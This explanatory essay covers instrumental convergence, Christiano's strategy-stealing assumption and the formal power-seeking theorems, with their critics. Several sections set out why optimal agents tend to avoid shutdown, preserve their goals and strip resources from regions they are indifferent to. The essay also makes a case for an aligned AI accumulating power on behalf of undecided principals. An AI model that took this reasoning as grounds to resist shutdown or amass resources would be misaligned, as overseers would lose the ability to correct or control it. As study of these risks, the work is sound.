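# Instrumental convergence and goal-neutral resource accumulation by aligned AI

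## What is goal-neutral accumulation, and why would an aligned AI practise it?

Goal-neutral accumulation is the gathering of resources by a plan that would be nearly the best one whatever final goal the resources end up serving. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what the people it serves want, could perhaps collect them for people who have not yet decided on their final goals. Few people could state their final goals for the next century, let alone the next million years. An AI that waited for them to decide before it earned or built anything would probably fall behind a rival whose goal was fixed from the start.

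### One per cent against ninety-nine

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines an unaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources, competing with humans who control the other 99%. Humans would like at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes, on average across the possible outcomes. They may not get this share, because the AI can direct all its resources towards one goal while humans still disagree about theirs.

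Jessica Taylor's earlier post *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* gives a reason to think that they could. Suppose the human side splits into 99 groups that each match the AI in resources and in skill at gaining more. There are then 100 equal parties, and each should expect a hundredth of the total, which gives the human groups 99% between them in expectation.

Her proof uses a simple game. Each player chooses an action, and the choices, together with some unknown fact about the environment, determine how one unit of "shares" is divided among the players. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they swap shares. For any whole number k greater than 1, if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the policy of everyone outside it (the opposition), it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.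 To do so, it splits off k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposition, and each group independently copies the opposition's policy. By symmetry, each of these groups expects the same amount as the opposition. These k equal expectations add up to at most one, so the opposition expects at most 1/k. The case of the 99 groups is this result with k = 100.

Taylor agreed in the discussion under her post that the result is modest: the majority keeps a fraction in proportion to its size and gains nothing more. Even that guaranteed fraction rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the shares. At 99% the steps are too small to matter. The copying policy needs coordination only inside each group, on the same scale as the AI's own, so the humans do not need to be better organised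 than the AI. This matters because a small party may be able to spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would spoil any plan that relied on secret coordination among all 99 groups.

Copying a rival's strategy is harder than it looks in the proof. In the game, an action is just a label that any player can choose, but in the real world the way to gain resources depends on an actor's position and what it already owns. A group in Norway cannot buy the copper mine that the AI has just bought in Chile. Taylor therefore interprets an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources, and she leaves open how anyone would work out such a method by watching a rival.

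The game also leaves out final goals. Shares are equally good for whoever holds them, and their total is fixed, so no player can gain by making everyone worse off. Applying the theorem to humans and an AI requires another premise, which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from the study of board games, where one can sometimes show that the second player has no winning strategy by supposing that there is one and letting the first player use it.

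### Why the influence has to be flexible

Flexible influence means resources and other power over the future whose use people can decide later. The flexibility matters because humans start out knowing less about their own goals than an AI that wants paperclips does. The AI can turn steel into wire on the first day and lose nothing by it, but humans who did the same might end up with wire they have no use for. To match the AI in a way they care about, humans need a version of its strategy that leaves them with influence they can still use for justice, art, animal welfare or whatever else they choose after long thought.

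In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that he prefers a request of the form "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". A user who instead says "start a car company", because car companies are supposed to be profitable, has chosen the means for the AI and may have chosen badly. The user may have no idea which resources will matter in the long run, but the AI is supposed to know, and its valuation of each resource should reflect everything that the unaligned AIs know about what will prove useful.

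Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, objected in the same exchange that people switch between this assumption and a stronger one, that humans who hold 99% of the flexible influence will also reach a good outcome with it. Goal-neutral accumulation would provide only the means, so humans could win the contest for influence outright and still fail to reach a good outcome. Christiano shares some of this worry, and fears that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

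### Instrumental convergence

The idea that the same resources can serve many ends is older than the contest. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is a drive to acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can still do work. He reasons that, for almost any goal, an agent with more of these can do more towards it.

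Omohundro's recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot has reason to want computing power to run its search and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, although neither is part of its goal. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added reasons to acquire resources early. An agent that does so can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Efficiency improvements are also worth finding early, because an agent has to discover them only once and then benefits for the rest of its existence. These are reasons for an aligned AI to start accumulating resources and improving its efficiency before its principals have finished thinking about what they want.

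The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual name and a more careful form in 2012. He argued that some instrumental values raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, the preservation of one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. His basic resources are much the same as Omohundro's, but he put more weight on technology. The value of time, space, matter and free energy depends on what an agent can make from them, and with mature technology it could make nearly anything. It could run its own mind faster or for longer, create new lives, or build backups and defences. Even an agent that cared about only a single planet could use surplus resources from elsewhere to guard that planet and to calculate how best to arrange it.

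Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that popular versions tend to omit. An agent without an easy way to acquire resources may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. An agent that arrives after competitors have taken the available resources may have none left to acquire. He also thought that observers could predict which instrumental values an agent would pursue but not the specific actions it would take to pursue them, which complicates the question here.

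### Useful, sought after, and gathered in the same way

Discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that resources are useful for most goals. This is a claim about means and ends, and it could be true even if no agent ever acted on it. It has exceptions, though they look contrived. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Having a lot of resources would get in the way of either goal.

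The claim that most agents would pursue resources goes further. It assumes that the agents notice that resources are useful, that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that nothing in their design holds them back. Omohundro's "unless" and Bostrom's latecomer both concern this claim. So, roughly, do the formal power-seeking theorems, which show that in certain models most goals are better served by options that leave more outcomes reachable.

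The claim that matters for an undecided public is that two given agents with different final goals would gather resources by the same plan. Their strategy overlap is the degree to which their best plans coincide. The claim does not follow from the other two. A sheep farmer and a data centre owner both find land useful and both try to buy it, but the farmer wants pasture and the data centre owner wants a flat site beside a power line. A buyer acting for one of them without knowing which would often choose the wrong land.

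Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, defines a convergent instrumental strategy as a set of strategies, X, that contains the best policies for most compactly describable goals. Its examples of goals are making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed, and a flourishing civilisation of happy beings across many galaxies. An agent with any of these goals would want to transport matter and energy efficiently. But if X holds every policy that moves matter efficiently, it may contain the best policy for each of the four goals even though the four agents would move different materials, to different places, at different speeds. Widening X makes convergence easier to establish but less useful for predicting what any particular agent will do.

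Goal-neutral accumulation needs an X so narrow that one plan can stand in for everything inside it. Write V_g(p) for the value of plan p to someone with final goal g, counted from zero for a person who ends up with nothing, and p_g for the plan that is best for that goal. A plan p is then goal-neutral over a set of goals if, for some small ε,

V_g(p) ≥ (1 − ε) · V_g(p_g) for every goal g in the set.

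The best plans can differ. The farmer and the data-centre owner could both do well from a fund that bought neither field and just grew, provided that each could later buy the right one at a fair price. High overlap between the best plans is the most direct way to satisfy the condition, but a compromise between differing plans can also satisfy it if it gives up little of what each plan would achieve.

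The size of ε depends on whether the compromise causes a one-time loss or slower growth. If keeping their options open makes the humans in Christiano's contest lose a tenth of their holdings once, their share falls only from 99% to about 98.9%. If it instead lets the AI's holdings grow 2% a year faster than theirs, the AI catches up in about 230 years and then pulls ahead. Over the periods at issue, even a slightly lower growth rate would leave the humans far behind, so the plans have to agree closely on whatever determines that rate.

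Omohundro's resource balance principle gives a reason to doubt that systems with different goals will always accumulate the same resources. He expects a rational system to shift resources among its parts until one more unit would add equally to expected utility in any of them. Because expected utility depends on the goal, two systems could both follow the principle and still settle on different mixtures of energy, computers and raw materials.

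### A paperclip maximiser and a human trust

If an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and a trust run by an aligned AI for a group of humans started with equal fortunes, they might invest in the same way during the accumulation phase, when owners gather and reinvest resources. Both might build power stations and chip factories, put the profits into more of the same, and fund research that makes the factories cheaper. Someone who read only their accounts could not tell them apart. They would differ in the spending phase, when each uses its resources for its final goal. The paperclip maximiser would melt everything down for wire, while the trust would ask its beneficiaries how they have decided to use the resources.

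On this view, strategy stealing is almost trivial. Christiano remarks that the aligned AI copies the strategy and the money goes into a different account. If the unaligned AI has found the most profitable factory to build, the aligned AI builds one like it, and its principals hold the shares. Uncertainty about their values doesn't disadvantage the humans during the accumulation phase, because no step in it requires them to settle what they value.

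This comparison assumes that the trust is free to use any method the maximiser uses. Omohundro lists the ways a system might get resources from others: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Most people would forbid their AI everything on this list except trade, whatever else they remain undecided about. If crime were profitable and went unpunished, the maximiser would soon have more than the trust. Law enforcement narrows that gap by making the forbidden methods unprofitable, and a majority that holds 99% of the resources is well placed to enforce the law.

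Christiano considers the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation to work from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Some have little to do with what anyone wants. The most obvious is that alignment may prove so hard that humans have no AI capable of copying the strategy. But at least three arise because final goals affect how a party accumulates resources. Humans are fragile and care about staying alive, which exposes them to threats that would not influence an AI. An AI that minds catastrophe less than humans do can pursue gains more recklessly. And a party that cares more about the distant future will save a larger share of what it earns.

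## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources. Other researchers have since tried to prove something similar in formal models, where "most goals" can be defined exactly. These power-seeking theorems prove less than their name suggests. The best-known one is about keeping options open, and the researchers who proved it only conjecture that the result extends to gathering resources.

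### Markov decision processes and the hub

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states and the agent chooses an action. The current state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's final goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

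The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how patient an agent is. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. If each step lasts a year, a discount rate of 5% corresponds to a γ of about 0.95. An optimal policy achieves the largest total discounted reward.

Suppose an agent can go left to a dead end, A, or right to a hub, from which it can move on to B or C. Once it reaches A, B or C, it stays there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A very patient agent ignores what it collects on the way and heads for whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal for two thirds of goals. With ten outcomes behind the hub instead of two, the share would be ten elevenths,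 or about 91%.

The agent has to be patient because the hub costs it a step. After dividing out common factors, going left is worth R(A) and going right is worth

(1 − γ) · R(hub) + γ · max(R(B), R(C)).

If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that R(A) falls below this amount equals the amount's average, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9, the hub is optimal for 65% of goals. As γ falls towards 0, the share falls towards half, because the choice increasingly depends only on the rewards at A and at the hub itself.

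### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of which the hub is a small instance. They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's power in a state s is therefore the average, over many reward functions R, of the best value it could attain from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

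Here V*_R(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can earn from s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

With uniform rewards, the power of A is 1/2 and the power of the hub is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This 2/3 is an amount of reward, and it matches the earlier two-thirds share of goals only because the draws are uniform. If the rewards instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the power of A would be 1 and that of the hub 1.5, but two thirds of goals would still favour the hub. Power depends on the distribution the goals are drawn from, and Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions give even a dead end the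 most power.

They therefore define "most" without relying on any one distribution, by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. An option is better for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour its rival. If the three end states in the hub example carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. A patient agent should go left in the two where A gets the 3, and right in the other four.

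More arrangements favour the hub than favour A. If A is best in an arrangement, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B best, so the agent should go right. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the hub as favour A. The arrangements in which C is best also favour the hub, and they make its total larger.

The general proofs all require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping some state labels turns every course the agent could take on the smaller side into one it could take on the larger side. One result holds for every discount factor, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The hub example does not meet this requirement, because the agent reaches A in one step and B in two. Another result concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. It compares only the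 states, or cycles of states, where the agent could end up, so it does cover the hub example.

Turner and colleagues apply this second result to shutdown, which designers often represent as a state that the agent can never leave. Shutting down then gives a patient agent only one outcome, while staying on gives it many to choose from, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other end points. Under most reward functions, it is therefore better not to die straight away, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's own score.

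The results hold for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The long-run result predicts where agents end up but not how they get there, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others, but they conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents present.

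For a trustee who acts on behalf of undecided people, the definition of power may be more useful than the theorem. Suppose the trustee has to choose at the fork now, and its principals will have made up their minds by the time it reaches the hub. With uniform rewards and great patience, going right is then worth 2/3 on average and going left 1/2, which are the two power figures. But a plan is goal-neutral only if it does nearly as well as the best plan for every goal in the set, and going right does not. When A turns out to be the best outcome, the trustee at the hub gets 1/2 on average where it could have had 3/4. Principals who value only A get nothing. Counting the goals for which the flexible option is best doesn't measure how much the other goals lose by it. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post on the theory, includes the related caveat that it describes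 a regularity across goals and does not tell readers when to seek power for their own.

### Why an indifferent agent strips a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) represents resources separately, which Turner and colleagues' model does not. Its universe consists of regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or add to them. The agent can use whatever comes back, along with any unspent resources, in any region at the next step. Technology counts as a resource too, since it lets the agent turn some resources into others. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it places on each region's final state.

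An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state makes no difference to the sum. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why such an agent would often interfere with the region anyway. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it always gives back the resources that went in and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it.

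Suppose the agent's best plan that extracts nothing from the region leaves enough idle resources to start a cheap lunch there. Adding the lunch cannot lower the agent's total utility, because the agent recovers the resources it put in and does not care what happens to the region. If the new resources allow any improvement elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

Caring about the region protects it only up to a point. If the agent values the region's best and worst states at most c apart, and a cheap lunch there would raise the total by more than c, every optimal plan still extracts something. In the paper's "Bit Universe" example, the agent values bits that are set to 1 and gives each region its own weight. It can burn a 1 for a unit of energy, permanently destroying that bit, and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If a 1 is worth 1 in the first region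 and 3 in the second, burning a bit in the first to set one in the second yields a net gain of 2.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is unimpressed by the result and compares it to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is valuable because it sets out the conditions under which the argument works. In this model, extra resources never hurt the agent, since it can leave them idle, and a "cheap lunch" uses only resources that the rest of the plan can spare.

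Those conditions can hold for an AI that accumulates resources peacefully. Solar panels in an unclaimed desert return more resources than it takes to build them, whatever the energy is for, provided that none of the principals' possible goals concerns the desert itself. The model is less reassuring where people already live in or own a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent would trade with others only as long as trade brought in more resources than force. The theorems also don't establish which resources are best to take. Every optimal plan takes something from the region, but two agents with different goals might take different things.

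### Agents that are not perfect planners

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy, so Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner summarises the work as showing that power-seeking tendencies arise under a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" decision procedures. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if someone can redirect it from one outcome to another by changing its settings.

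The hub example shows why the agent doesn't have to be optimal. An agent that always sought its worst outcome would also go right in two thirds of cases, because B or C is the worst of the three as often as one of them is the best. The result depends on having two targets on the right and one on the left, and on a procedure that someone can aim at any of them. Turner notes that useful AI training processes are often retargetable in this way. He also reports a lower bound on the strength of the tendency. As the power at stake grows, a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking, much as the hub's share grew with the number of outcomes behind it. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli extend this to advanced trained agents but label the extension speculation. It assumes that different reward settings would train different internal goals into the agent.

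Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, relaxed a different assumption, that every shuffled version of a reward function counts equally, since training rules some versions out. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training and assumed that the agent learns one of these. Under their simplifying assumptions, an agent in a new situation where it could either accept or avoid shutdown would probably avoid it. Thorstad groups this result with those of Turner and his co-authors, as a claim about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but not yet about pursuing power.

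### What randomly drawn desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea of convergence without assuming anything about what the agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world might turn out, and he draws these numbers at random. Every world has the same expected value, a value above that average is as likely as one equally far below it, and the values of different worlds are independent. He then specifies a decision she faces and asks which act she would favour given her desires.

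If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, whatever the acts are. Biases appear only when she has more than two acts to choose from or faces a series of choices. Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia's first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That root is 1 for an act with a single certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The more certain act has the wider spread, so it is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. The bias can be slight. In Gallow's three-act example, Sia chooses the acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that if each of three acts leads to its own set of worlds,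 Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 25%.

She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Keeping them gets her the better of two worlds, while changing them gets her one particular world. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all the worlds' values follow the same distribution, the probability is two thirds, as it was for the hub. He expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, but not all. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

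The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the first is the best in only a tenth of cases, so she waits in the other nine tenths. This bias can be strong, but it is towards the possibility of further choices, and she may not live to make them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, if she can commit to a plan at the start, she will very probably play, because most possible plans begin that way.

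Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she cannot tell in advance what she would choose afterwards. He also stresses that a bias towards an act makes it more likely than the alternatives, but not necessarily likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

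This objection does bear on peaceful accumulation, because it casts doubt on whether gathering resources is worthwhile for an agent at all. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, any detour to gather resources would delay her. Gallow could better achieve his ends with a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

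But his result depends heavily on drawing desires at random. Under a random draw, liking a world with a thousand cured patients gives no reason to like a world with a thousand and one. The goals that an undecided public might settle on are rarely like that. People who want cures, cathedrals or forests usually want more of them, and resources buy more. For such goals there is again a case for gathering resources, but it rests on an assumption about what people want, not on rationality alone. Even among random desires, the third bias could favor gathering a large fund at little cost, because the fund leaves its owner more choices.

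### Which objections concern only catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of his argument, Thorstad (2026) calls the familiar claim that power would help with many goals "goal realization", and the equally familiar claim that many agents would pursue power "goal pursuit". He adds a third claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

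Arguments that AI will destroy or subjugate humanity depend on the catastrophic claim, but goal-neutral accumulation requires only that resources help with the goals the principals might adopt and that the AI gather them by means the principals accept. Even the middle claim may be of limited use for prediction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but notes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

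Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues shift the premise. Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the claim that agents would seize resources from others is a conjecture. This gap matters for peaceful accumulation too, since none of the theorems proves that buying power stations keeps options open. Thorstad adds that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and that an agent might seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. This point counts against predictions of catastrophe but not against the claim that an aligned AI would seek power, since it would do so for reasons like these.

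His 2024 paper raises three challenges that leave peaceful accumulation untouched:

- The "wise fool" problem is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity and yet too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.
- Designer neutrality means that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. In the Bit Universe, for example, designers could give the region where humans live a large weight, and the agent would then move cheap resources into that region.
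- Amorality is the lack of moral understanding or motivation in the agents that the theorems describe, which leaves open what an agent with more of either would do.

The idea of goal-neutral accumulation rests on the assumption that the designers have succeeded in aligning the AI, so it doesn't require agents that are foolish, carelessly designed or amoral. The hope is that the AI will bring people cheap resources.

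Another of Thorstad's challenges does apply to the hub example. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose eight such states replace the dead end A. Eight of the ten places to end up are now on the left, so a patient agent should go left for four fifths of goals. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers can remove the danger by building Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, they can no longer use the number of states to predict what agents will do, and their argument about shutdown depends on doing so.

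Anyone who uses the hub to argue for flexible resources faces the same difficulty. The two-thirds result treats B and C as separate chances to satisfy a goal, but a fund that can buy ten brands of identical steel wire is hardly more flexible than a fund that can buy one. The argument works only if the options behind the hub differ in ways the principals might care about. Someone has to show this case by case, because it does not follow from the number of states.

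Thorstad's remaining challenge is that the shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own reward function, so the shuffled versions play no part in its decisions. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts would increase the number of shuffles that produce a wrongdoer without making the helper any more dangerous. The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals, and the model doesn't cover how agents acquire their goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this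 may be hard.

This is a strong objection to predictions of catastrophe. It has much less force when the principals are undecided, because they really might end up wanting A, B or C, and their trustee has to plan for all three. Turner's thesis models a similar situation as a game in which a human tells the AI its objective only after play has begun. Until then, the AI maximises its expected performance over the objectives that seem plausible. Each goal should be weighted by the probability that the principals will settle on it, and there is no reason for these probabilities to be equal. If there is a 90% chance that they will want only A, the trustee should go left, however many outcomes lie behind the hub.

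## Would two agents with different goals follow the same plan?

The power-seeking theorems are about individual goals, while strategy overlap concerns pairs of agents. In the hub example, which illustrates the work of Turner and colleagues, two thirds of goals favour going right to the hub. If two patient agents have unrelated goals, both go right in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases, so fewer than half of such pairs meet at the hub even though most goals favour it. Both agents go left to the dead end in another 1/9 of cases, and they split up at the first fork in the remaining 4/9.

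### Together at the hub, apart at the end

If the hub leads to n outcomes instead of two, a patient agent goes right with probability n/(n + 1), so two agents with independent goals both go right with probability (n/(n + 1))². They want the same end state with probability 1/(n + 1), because the second agent is equally likely to prefer any of the n + 1 outcomes, whichever one the first likes best.

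| Outcomes behind the hub | Both agents choose the hub | Both want the same end state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 33% |
| 9 | 81% | 10% |
| 99 | 98% | 1% |

A larger hub makes the agents more likely to agree on the first move but less likely to agree on the last. Larger groups also agree less often than pairs. Suppose the 99 human groups in Christiano's contest had independent goals and 99 outcomes lay behind the hub. The chance that the hub suited every group would be 0.99^99, or about 37%, although on average only about one group would prefer to go left.

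How long two agents follow the same plan depends on the steps after the hub. Suppose each agent's goal is picked at random from 64 outcomes reachable from the hub, and each of six successive choices halves the outcomes still reachable. Two agents that reach the hub together will make the same first choice in half of cases, the same first two choices in a quarter, and the same six choices in one in 64. Goal-neutral accumulation therefore needs a long series of shared steps, with the choices that separate the agents near the end.

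Edouard Harris, who studied power in simulated mazes with Simon Suo, imagines that AIs whose goals are to maximise paperclips, thumbtacks or pencils might all turn the Earth into computing hardware before their plans diverged. He calls this scenario hypothetical and suggests testing it on a small scale by running agents through a maze and plotting their power at each step to see whether it rises and then falls.

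A perfectly patient agent's power could never rise, because any outcome it can reach from its next position is already reachable from its present one. A commenter pointed out that babies would then have more power than adults, and Harris agreed. Power can rise only if delay matters, because then it is useful to move closer to many destinations. In one of the mazes, an agent at a junction near the edge may need ten or more steps to reach its goal, while an agent at a central junction needs at most seven. On this view, gathering resources reduces the time an agent will need to reach whatever goal it later has.

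### When every agent agrees

Tarsney works out when agents with unknown goals are certain to make the same choice. His agent moves through a finite decision tree in which some forks are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries are available, and the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

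To represent ignorance about the agent's final goal, Tarsney generates its utility function at random, under three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes always gives an equally likely utility function.
- No range of possible utility functions has zero probability, apart from ranges too thin to have any volume.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

He does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or follow any particular distribution. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two of them, is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

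Only absolute convergence guarantees that agents' strategies overlap. Strict convergence could mean that a random agent takes the higher-ranked option 51% of the time. Two independent agents would then both take it in 26% of cases, and they would make the same choice, whichever it was, in 50.02% of cases, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a larger set of lotteries, and he gives "larger" four possible meanings.

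| Power relation | Position X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and every slight variation on each of them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once someone has relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once someone has relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

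The hub beats the dead end only under relabelling, since an agent at the hub cannot get A. Tarsney gives an example in which one option has more power under relabelling but is no more likely to be chosen. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power in the sense of permuted inclusion, since swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery only offers a higher probability of outcome 2, which doesn't help an agent that prefers outcome 1.

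Goal-neutral accumulation requires interiority, meaning that more resources would widen the agent's options in every direction. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes, each with a probability of 1/3, and can't change those probabilities. More money would let it move a tenth of the total probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three, it would gain by moving probability from its worst outcome to its best, so an observer who doesn't know which outcome it prefers can still predict that it will take the money.

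Agents that all want the money may still differ in how much they would risk for it. Tarsney points out that each would accept a small enough risk to get it. An agent that values two of the three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 starts with an expected utility of 2/3, and the money would add 1/10. It would accept up to a 13% chance of its worst outcome for it. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 would accept up to 23%, so only this second agent would take a gamble with a 20% chance of its worst outcome.

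Survival and information fit the weaker relation of inclusion. A dead agent has only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, which a living agent could usually also get by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so it loses no options. Tarsney concedes that these results are elementary, and he quotes Gallow's warning that one can define power so that its usefulness is a tautology. He thinks the results are still informative, partly because they show that agents may give something up to gain power.

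He is more cautious about resources. He gives money, energy and computing power as examples of what might widen an agent's options without removing any, but says that treating them this way takes quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A power station built on a wetland helps its owner pursue nearly any goal except preserving the wetland. One such exception is enough to remove the guarantee that every agent would want the power station.

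### Why no scale of power covers every choice

A complete scale of power would let an AI compare any two positions and choose the more powerful one on behalf of people with unknown goals. Tarsney proves that no such scale can predict what random agents prefer, even in the weak sense, when there are three or more outcomes.

The agent chooses between two positions. In one, it can remove any one of ten outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome, but only 11/12 by boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It gets 3/12 by boosting the good outcome, but only 1/9 by removing a bad one.

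If nearly all random agents are easy to please, most will choose to remove an outcome, whereas if nearly all are hard to please, most will choose to boost one. For example, people who would be happy with almost any future except a nuclear war want protection against that war, while people who would be happy with only one kind of future want the means to bring it about. Tarsney's three conditions allow either population, so a scale that ranked one position above the other, or ranked them equal, would be wrong about at least one population.

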